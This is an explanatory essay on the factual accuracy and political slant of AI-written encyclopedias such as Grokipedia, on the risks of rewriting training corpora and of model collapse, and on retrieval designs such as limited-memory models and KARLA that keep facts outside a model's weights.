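Saeed and Razniewski (2026) ran the largest check of individual claims in *LLMpedia*. They took 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia article, and had a small OpenAI model compare the claims with evidence. For comparison, they also tested their own encyclopedia, LLMpedia, which GPT-5-mini wrote without looking anything up. The figures are percentages of claims.

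| Encyclopedia | Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | Wikipedia | 79.1 | 1.8 | 19.1 |
| LLMpedia | Wikipedia | 86.0 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| Grokipedia | 133 selected websites | 73.4 | 1.7 | 24.9 |
| LLMpedia | 133 selected websites | 76.3 | 0.7 | 23.0 |

The comparison with Wikipedia can't show that Grokipedia improves on it, because the test counts a claim as contradicted even when Grok has corrected a real mistake in Wikipedia. Such corrections probably don't explain many of the contradictions, since the second comparison excludes Wikipedia and gives almost the same rate. The figures for contradicted claims are also the least reliable. In a sample of 99 verdicts, the model had labelled 33 claims as contradicted, and a human annotator agreed with only 24 of them.

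A person who knows a subject well can find errors that a program misses. Bill Adair founded PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published Tuquero's article. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), which Nieman Lab published in November, he assessed the two Grokipedia articles about himself. One merges his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. A knowledge base that gives each person a separate number makes that mistake harder to make. The other article is about the right man but contains 32 errors in 5,600 words. Adair attributes seven of these to hallucination, including an award he never won. Wikipedia's article about him has 700 words and no errors.

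Other errors come from the sources. In *Grokipedia*, his first look at the site, Wikipedia co-founder turned critic Larry Sanger traces several inaccuracies to bad sources that Grok didn't question. Steven Pruitt, a prolific Wikipedia editor, told Harrison for *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* that his own entry lists him as working for a company he has left.

Critics also found things to praise. Adair thinks that Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and that it can add balance. The Wikipedia article about him dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. Triedman and Mantzarlis prefer Grokipedia's article on the actress Ellen David, which has a readable summary and a table where Wikipedia has one very long sentence. DiResta and Robertson call many of the articles thorough and well structured. PolitiFact withdrew one of its criticisms, about the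 order of the Nobel Prize ceremony, because Grokipedia had been right.

### Politics without false sentences

Musk presented Grokipedia as a remedy for Wikipedia's political bias. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia to socially liberal ones. Grok, one of the four models, also rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though by the smallest margin.

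*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found that Grokipedia's biographies of strongly conservative American politicians read as more conservative than Wikipedia's, and those of strong liberals as more liberal, which suggests that the pattern is not simple favouritism. Koch and Posztos used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence in a biography, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's *lean* is the first probability minus the second, averaged over the biography. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the slope of lean against how conservatively each person had voted was 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia. Republicans in races where Musk's political committee spent heavily showed no clear extra shift.

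Koch and Posztos give the example of Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia reports that he signed it, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives is almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's, though both sentences could be true. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't reliably tell an author who shares a position from one who describes it, but the example shows that a rewrite can change the slant of a corpus in ways that checking individual facts wouldn't detect.

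### When correction makes a text worse

None of these studies measured how many of Wikipedia's errors Grok removed, which is the number that matters most for Musk's plan. A small calculation shows what it would have to be. Suppose a share $e$ of the statements in a text are false. The model recognises and repairs a share $d$ of these, but it also turns a share $n$ of the true statements into false ones. Afterwards, the share of false statements is

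$$e' = e(1-d) + (1-e)\,n$$

If 300 of 10,000 statements are false and a model repairs 60% of those, 120 errors remain. If it also spoils 1% of the 9,700 true statements, it adds 97 errors, for a total of 217. The table shows how the result changes with the initial error rate and the share of true statements the model spoils, keeping the repair rate at 60%.

| False in the source | True statements spoiled | False before | False after |
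|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 300 | 217 |
| 3% | 2% | 300 | 314 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 50 | about 120 |

Rewriting helps only if $n$ is less than $ed/(1-e)$, which is 1.9% for the first text and 0.3% for the more accurate one. The model must therefore introduce fewer errors when the source is more accurate. This makes it worrying that Grok concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's highest-quality articles, as Triedman and Mantzarlis found in a random sample of 30,000 articles. Adair's biography had no errors to remove, so changing its facts could only make it less accurate.

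Running the model again may not help. The model missed 120 errors on the first pass, and there is no obvious reason it would detect them on a second. If the second pass repairs none of the remaining errors and again makes 1% of the true statements false, the total number of errors rises from 217 to 315, more than the original text had.

People confirmed only about half of the contradictions that CLAIRE flagged in Wikipedia, so a program that rewrote every flagged fact would have made nearly half of its changes without good reason. CLAIRE avoids this by leaving the decision to a person. Sanger similarly suggests that, for Grokipedia, Grok should list the points where its confidence is low and send them to people who know the subject.

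The errors that survive are also not random. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 documents give Australia's capital as Sydney. A model that learned from those documents and always picks the more probable answer would "correct" the 30 atlases, so the rewritten corpus would name Sydney every time. A check for self-consistency would find nothing wrong, and the only evidence for Canberra would be gone. A model that had learned the right answer elsewhere would correct the 70 blogs instead. Rewriting therefore spreads the model's own answers through the corpus, which helps where the model is more accurate than the typical document and hurts where it has learned a popular misconception.

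A model that searches the web while writing, as Grok does, can get information it lacks. But the result depends on the sources it finds, and some of those may be copies of others. If a crawler collects both a Wikipedia article and Grokipedia's version of it, a method that estimates reliability from agreement between sources will count one source as two.

### Rephrased text in ordinary pretraining

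Developers already train on a lot of text that models have rewritten, but usually for purposes other than correcting errors. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrase web pages in several styles, such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format. Training on a mixture of the paraphrases and the original pages reached the same performance about three times faster than training on the originals alone. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a public corpus released later that year, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which models generated 1.9 trillion.

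Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described a similar step in its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2. In one test, a model trained ten times on a set of original texts answered 23.8% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, while a model trained once on each of ten rephrasings answered 28.9%. The gain fits the biography experiments, where varied wording made facts easier to recall.

Moonshot AI also compared the meaning of each rephrased passage with that of its source. Like the ratings of KELM's sentences, this checks faithfulness to the source, not truth. None of the three reports describes checking the statements against outside evidence. So rephrasing usually aims to keep the original's content, including its errors, while Musk's plan would have the model change it.

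### Model collapse

Repeated rewriting could also lead to what Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called *model collapse* in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new corpus, trained the next model on that corpus, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. After nine rounds, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

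Rare facts are vulnerable even if every model in the chain is perfect. Suppose a corpus has $N$ documents and a fact appears in one of them. A model that reproduces the frequencies exactly generates $N$ new documents, each with a $1/N$ chance of containing the fact. The chance that none of them does is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

where $e$ is here the mathematical constant 2.718. Once the fact is missing, later models have nothing to learn it from. By the same reasoning, about 84% of such singleton facts would be gone after ten generations.

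The usual reply is that nobody has to throw the original away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), analysed the question for linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, later generations add less and less, and the error never exceeds

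$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times that of the first generation. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast. The reply isn't the last word, since Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. But it makes the extreme outcome in *Nature* look avoidable.

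The remedy of keeping the original documents conflicts with a plan to delete errors, because it preserves mistakes along with rare facts. Replacing the documents removes the protection for those facts. A model that rewrites documents has one advantage over the models in Shumailov's chain, because it works from a source text and can copy a rare fact instead of having to reproduce it from memory. But it may mistake the fact for an error, since a statement that appears only once has nothing else in the corpus to support it.

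### Who decides what counts as an error

Under Musk's plan, the company that trains the rewriting model makes the decision. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised and reversed it. If a similar instruction were applied when rewriting a corpus, it would affect every model trained on that corpus and be much harder to undo.

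People outside the company have some influence through suggested edits. The journalist Charlie Savage got Grok to remove events that it had invented about him. Savage (2026) quotes Grok's explanation in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*. The explanation relied partly on his blog post denying the events, which it treated as reliable because he was the subject of the article. The removal was correct, but someone could also publish a denial to get a true and embarrassing story removed.

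Wikipedia leaves decisions about its content to many volunteers, who argue in public, and its list of acceptable sources is disputed. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta notes that Sanger wants Wikipedia to treat The Epoch Times as reliable, and warns that whoever controls such lists controls what machines learn.

Governments can also set the standard. President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements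 into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Some of the order's examples are plain errors, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. But the order also treats incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as ideological, and how far either exists is partly an empirical question. A model that reports the research on them could satisfy the first principle and still appear to violate the second.

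In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as a summary of the model's training and evaluation, rules for acceptable use, and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't include a list of correct answers. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, defended the order, saying it doesn't tell companies what their models must or must not output. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the order an attempt at censorship and argued that developers who fear losing contracts will abandon work on reducing bias, which would make their models less accurate.

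Chilson is right about the text, and a requirement to disclose is much milder than a list of approved facts. The critics worry about what vendors will do when nobody can say in advance which answers comply. Vlahos and colleagues' results suggest that this uncertainty is real. They gave four judges the same articles and written definition of neutrality, and DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral while Anthropic's rated 25% neutral.

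## KARLA and limited-memory models: moving facts back out of the weights

Source labels, synthetic documents and rewritten corpora are ways of getting better facts into a model's parameters, or *weights*. A developer can instead train the model mainly for language and keep the facts in a store that the model queries while it writes. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces this idea through systems such as REALM and RETRO, which retrieve passages of text. Google used REALM to test the KELM sentences, and RETRO showed that a model with a large external store can match a bigger model that has no store. Two newer designs, limited-memory language models and KARLA, look up single facts, and their training avoids rewarding the model for memorising facts it can look up.

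### How much a model can hold

One argument for a separate store is that keeping facts in a model's weights takes many parameters. When trained only on biographies of invented people, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 appearances of each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. The 2-bit figure held for GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and other designs came close. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each after training made no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the figure to 0.7. These conditions were favourable because the corpus contained no other text, and adding junk text lowered the figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter and gives a range of 2 to 4.

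Wikidata contains about 15 billion triples, according to Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. Suppose that the object of an average triple takes 16 bits, as a birth date does in the invented biographies. The number of parameters needed to store them all is then

$$\frac{15\times 10^9 \text{ triples} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{2 \text{ bits per parameter}} = 120\times 10^9$$

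or 120 billion. At 3.6 bits per parameter the answer is 67 billion, and at 1 bit it is 240 billion. The 16 bits are a guess, and the calculation ignores the cost of storing the subjects' names. Training looks like a bigger obstacle than size. If each triple takes a sentence of 20 tokens, showing the model every triple 1,000 times takes 300 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as Nemotron-CC contains.

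Lu and colleagues reach a higher estimate of a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, based on their own experiments. They tested models with at most half a billion parameters, so their estimate extrapolates a linear trend about two thousandfold. They also found that models waste capacity on redundant facts. Training on the same facts in both directions took up about as much capacity as training on two unrelated sets. Similarly, a model that had memorised the longitudes of two companies still had to memorise the difference between those longitudes as a new fact.

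The capacity argument is weaker for common knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Capacity matters most for small models and for the many facts that few documents mention.

### Limited-memory language models

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, proposed the design that they now call a limited-memory language model. Their example is a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio. The general knowledge that people are born on some date and in some place helps a model predict any biography, so it belongs in the weights. Napoleon's date of birth helps with hardly any other sentence, so it belongs in a database, where the model learns to look it up.

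1. GPT-4o goes through 1,000 documents, marks the specific facts and writes a lookup for each. For the date, the lookup consists of the entity "Napoleon", the relation "birth date" and the value "15 August 1769".
2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model filters out bad lookups. A second one trains on the rest and adds lookups to a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens. The resulting 54.6 million triples form the database.
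3. A new model trains from scratch on the annotated text, with the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 if token $x_t$ belongs to a value returned by the database and 1 otherwise. Training therefore rewards the model for asking for Napoleon's date of birth, and for continuing sensibly once it has the answer, but not for predicting the returned date.

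4. When the finished model writes "Napoleon was born on", it produces a marker that opens a lookup, followed by the entity and the relation. A program finds the database entry with the most similar wording and inserts its value, and the model carries on writing.

The researchers trained models with up to 382 million parameters. They tested the models by having them complete statements from T-REx and write short biographies, scored by the share of claims that a trusted source supports. These are the results for the largest model, in percent.

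| Model | Biographies | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the same text | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Limited-memory training | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Limited-memory training, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The database more than doubled the score for biographies, bringing it close to that of a model 18 times as large, though most of the claims were still unsupported. The low scores without the database suggest that the model memorised less than usual. It still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, perhaps partly because some answers are easy to guess. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

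### KARLA

Limited-memory models must be pretrained from scratch, and their database comes from the training text. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) instead start with a trained model and an existing knowledge base. They fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to query YAGO, a general knowledge base with 109 million facts, and made separate versions for PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge base.

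For the YAGO training data, GPT-5 mini wrote 36,929 encyclopedia-style paragraphs from sampled triples and marked where each triple's object appeared. Each of 99 relations was sampled at least 1,000 times, because the models hardly learned to query at all with 100 examples per relation. The researchers replaced the results of a tenth of the lookups with a failure marker so that the model would learn to handle missing results. As in limited-memory training, the loss excludes the returned values. The model has to learn the relations but not the facts, so the training set doesn't need to grow with the knowledge base.

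Suppose a user asks how many people live in Paris.

1. A program matches "Paris" to an entry in YAGO and adds a short description of the city to the prompt.
2. The model writes "Paris has a population of". In place of a number, it produces a single token that stands for the relation "total population". Every relation has its own token, so the model can't invent one that YAGO lacks.
3. The model adds the subject of the query, "Paris", and generation pauses.
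4. The program finds the ten entries most similar to that name, and a small language model picks the one that fits the context. The program then fetches the value, 2,047,602.
5. The program inserts the number and the model continues the sentence. If YAGO has no value, the program inserts the failure marker, and the model answers from memory.

The table compares KARLA with other ways of using the same models. The PopQA questions here are about obscure subjects, and the biographies are scored as before. All figures are percentages.

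| Method | PopQA, 0.6 billion | PopQA, 8 billion | Biographies, 0.6 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.4 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Instructions for making queries, no training | 15.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| The subject's YAGO facts in the prompt | 54.5 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| KARLA | 78.6 | 80.6 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| KARLA with an empty knowledge base | 17.7 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 35.9 |

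With KARLA, the smallest model did far better on PopQA than the largest model did from memory, and nearly as well as the largest model with KARLA. But PopQA's questions come from Wikidata triples, and so do many of YAGO's facts. The researchers also replaced ambiguous names in the questions with Wikipedia titles. The test therefore mainly shows that the model can find entries that YAGO is likely to contain.

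Crespin and colleagues write that KARLA beats putting the facts in the prompt on both tests. For biographies, their figures show this only for the 4-billion-parameter model. KARLA's biographies were more informative, though, with about 39 claims each from the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 30 when the facts were in the prompt.

### Changing and deleting facts

If an editor changes Napoleon's birthplace in the database from Ajaccio to Bastia, the next lookup returns "Bastia" and the limited-memory model can write that he was born there, without retraining. Crespin and colleagues tested such changes on a larger scale by giving each of 400 YAGO entities all the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might receive London's population, area and location. KARLA immediately gave the new answer to 96.1% of 1,072 questions. Ordinary models needed hundreds of steps of fine-tuning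 on the altered facts to approach acceptable accuracy.

Editing an entry is only sure to change the value it returns. If an editor changes Napoleon's birthplace to Marseille, the model may still add "in Corsica" from memory or from a separate entry that nobody changed. The sentence would then contradict itself, and neither system checks for this.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with questions about 200 invented authors. After they removed the entries for 5% of the data from the database, a statistical test could not tell the model apart from one that had never trained on those authors. The model's other answers were as good as before, whereas the best method for removing facts from the weights of an ordinary model made its other answers worse.

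Deletion is less reliable when the model has seen the fact in ordinary text. An annotation program will miss some mentions of a fact in a large corpus, and a limited-memory model trains on those as ordinary text. The problem is bigger for KARLA because Qwen3 had already undergone ordinary pretraining. If an editor deletes a fact from YAGO, the lookup fails and the model falls back on its memory, which may still contain the deleted fact. The failure marker at least shows where the model fell back on memory.

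Both systems also restore some provenance. KARLA can mark each inserted value and link it to a triple. Inserted values made up 22% of the tokens in the YAGO test passages, and the rest of the text has no such link. A triple without a reference also doesn't show where the fact originally came from.

### When a lookup goes wrong

KARLA's models can write a well-formed query for the wrong fact. On new passages, they produced the right subject over 99% of the time but the right YAGO relation only 87% to 91% of the time, because several relations may fit the same sentence. If a relation has several values, KARLA picks one at random. With both of Louis Armstrong's birth dates in the store, it could give 1900 in one answer and 1901 in the next.

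The store can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues' database includes any mistakes their annotation models made when extracting facts, and because it matches entries by similar wording, it can return a similarly worded entry instead of the right one. The model repeats these errors, although they are easier to trace than errors in the weights.

Both systems look up a value from a subject and a relation. A knowledge base can also search in reverse, for example to find people born in Ajaccio, but these models can't make such a query unless the store also contains the reverse relation. They therefore don't get the full benefit of a knowledge base in overcoming the reversal curse.

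Many facts don't fit into triples, as Cycorp's example of the narrowing pipe showed. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores short passages of free text instead. When the model produces a marker for a fact, the program searches the store using the model's hidden state at that point, rather than a query written in words, and inserts the best match. This method extracted about 240 million entries from the same Wikipedia corpus, compared with 145 million triples for the older method. Adding educational web pages brought the total to 2.2 billion.

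Feldman and colleagues report that their 360-million-parameter model does about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified. Their model had a store of facts, so the result reflects the store more than the knowledge in the models themselves. Each entry in the store is still readable and linked to a source document, but a person checking an answer can no longer read the query, which makes it harder to see why a lookup returned the wrong passage.

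### Documents and web search

The more common approach is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt. It needs no triples and works well for new facts. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia passages about American events that took place after their models' training data ended. Mistral 7B got 48.1% right before fine-tuning and 50.4% after fine-tuning on the relevant articles. Adding ten paraphrases of each passage raised this to 58.8%, but retrieval without fine-tuning reached 87.5%. Writing the questions from the same passages favours retrieval, and later methods have narrowed the gap by training on far more synthetic text.

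Zhao and colleagues compared retrieval with a limited-memory model, using models with about 355 million parameters. The baseline model, given four retrieved Wikipedia articles, scored 75.8% on T-REx, compared with 58.7% for the limited-memory model. On biographies, the limited-memory model did better, scoring 23.9% to the baseline's 20.1%. The comparison may not be fair, because the baseline's scores without retrieval match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, not those of the model trained on the same Wikipedia text as the limited-memory model.

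A model can be given the right text in its prompt and still contradict it. In Crespin and colleagues' test with altered facts, a model that had the new facts in its prompt gave the new answer 87.3% of the time. Otherwise it gave either the old fact or a value that matched neither. It followed the source 89.1% of the time for the least popular quarter of the subjects, but only 77.8% for the most popular quarter. KARLA scored above 95% in every group, because the program inserts the value and the model can't change it. The prompted model would presumably do better with accurate sources, since the altered facts often contradicted what it had learned.

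With web search, an answer also depends on which pages the search finds. A score such as Gemini 3 Pro's 83.8% on FACTS with search combines errors from failed searches, unreliable pages and misread pages, so it doesn't measure how often models misstate their sources. Models do sometimes use unreliable pages, as when GPT-5.2 took false details about a historian from Grokipedia.

Learning to search during pretraining may help. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, added search queries and results to ordinary pretraining text and left the results out of the loss. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters matched or beat a conventionally pretrained one with 3.3 billion on tests of factual knowledge. The advantage remained after both kinds of model were fine-tuned on examples of searching. Models that learned to search in pretraining were also more likely to follow a search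 result that contradicted an established fact. This is useful when the fact has changed, but it also makes false web pages more likely to mislead the model.

### Whether reasoning needs facts in the weights

The main objection to moving facts out of a model is that the model needs knowledge to decide what to look up. Crespin and colleagues conclude that retrieval and knowledge in the weights are "entangled rather than substitutable". For example, it is hard to think of a sensible query about 9-hydroxyrisperidone without knowing that it is a drug. When the researchers removed the short descriptions of entities from the prompt, KARLA's PopQA scores fell by 13 to 23 points, and the smallest model lost the most. Because those descriptions come from the store, the model doesn't need to have memorised what each entity is, but it still needs to know what people usually want to know about, say, a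 drug.

The objection is stronger for reasoning that nobody has planned. A doctor who remembers that a drug can disturb the heart's rhythm may notice a danger when a patient mentions a second prescription. A model that makes a lookup only when it is about to write a fact may never look up the drug's effect on the heart. Crespin and colleagues leave questions that need several linked queries to future work, and Zhao and colleagues do the same for complex reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' models did as well as ordinary ones on five tests of language understanding, but models of that size can't reason much.

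On the other hand, having a fact in the weights doesn't mean a model can use it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compares two models that had learned the same plainly stated facts equally well. When asked for the facts as a list, a format neither had practised, one scored 0% and the other 97.7%. The reversal curse and Lu and colleagues' results on redundant facts also suggest that models often fail to connect what they have memorised. Searching can also support some reasoning, since half of the factual tests Ponkshe and colleagues used require combining several facts, and the model is allowed two searches per question.

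Zhao and colleagues propose removing only specific facts about particular things from the weights, but it isn't obvious where to draw the line between those facts and the knowledge that should stay. For example, a drug's effect on the heart is a specific fact that fits easily into a triple, but the doctor had to remember it to know there was something to check.
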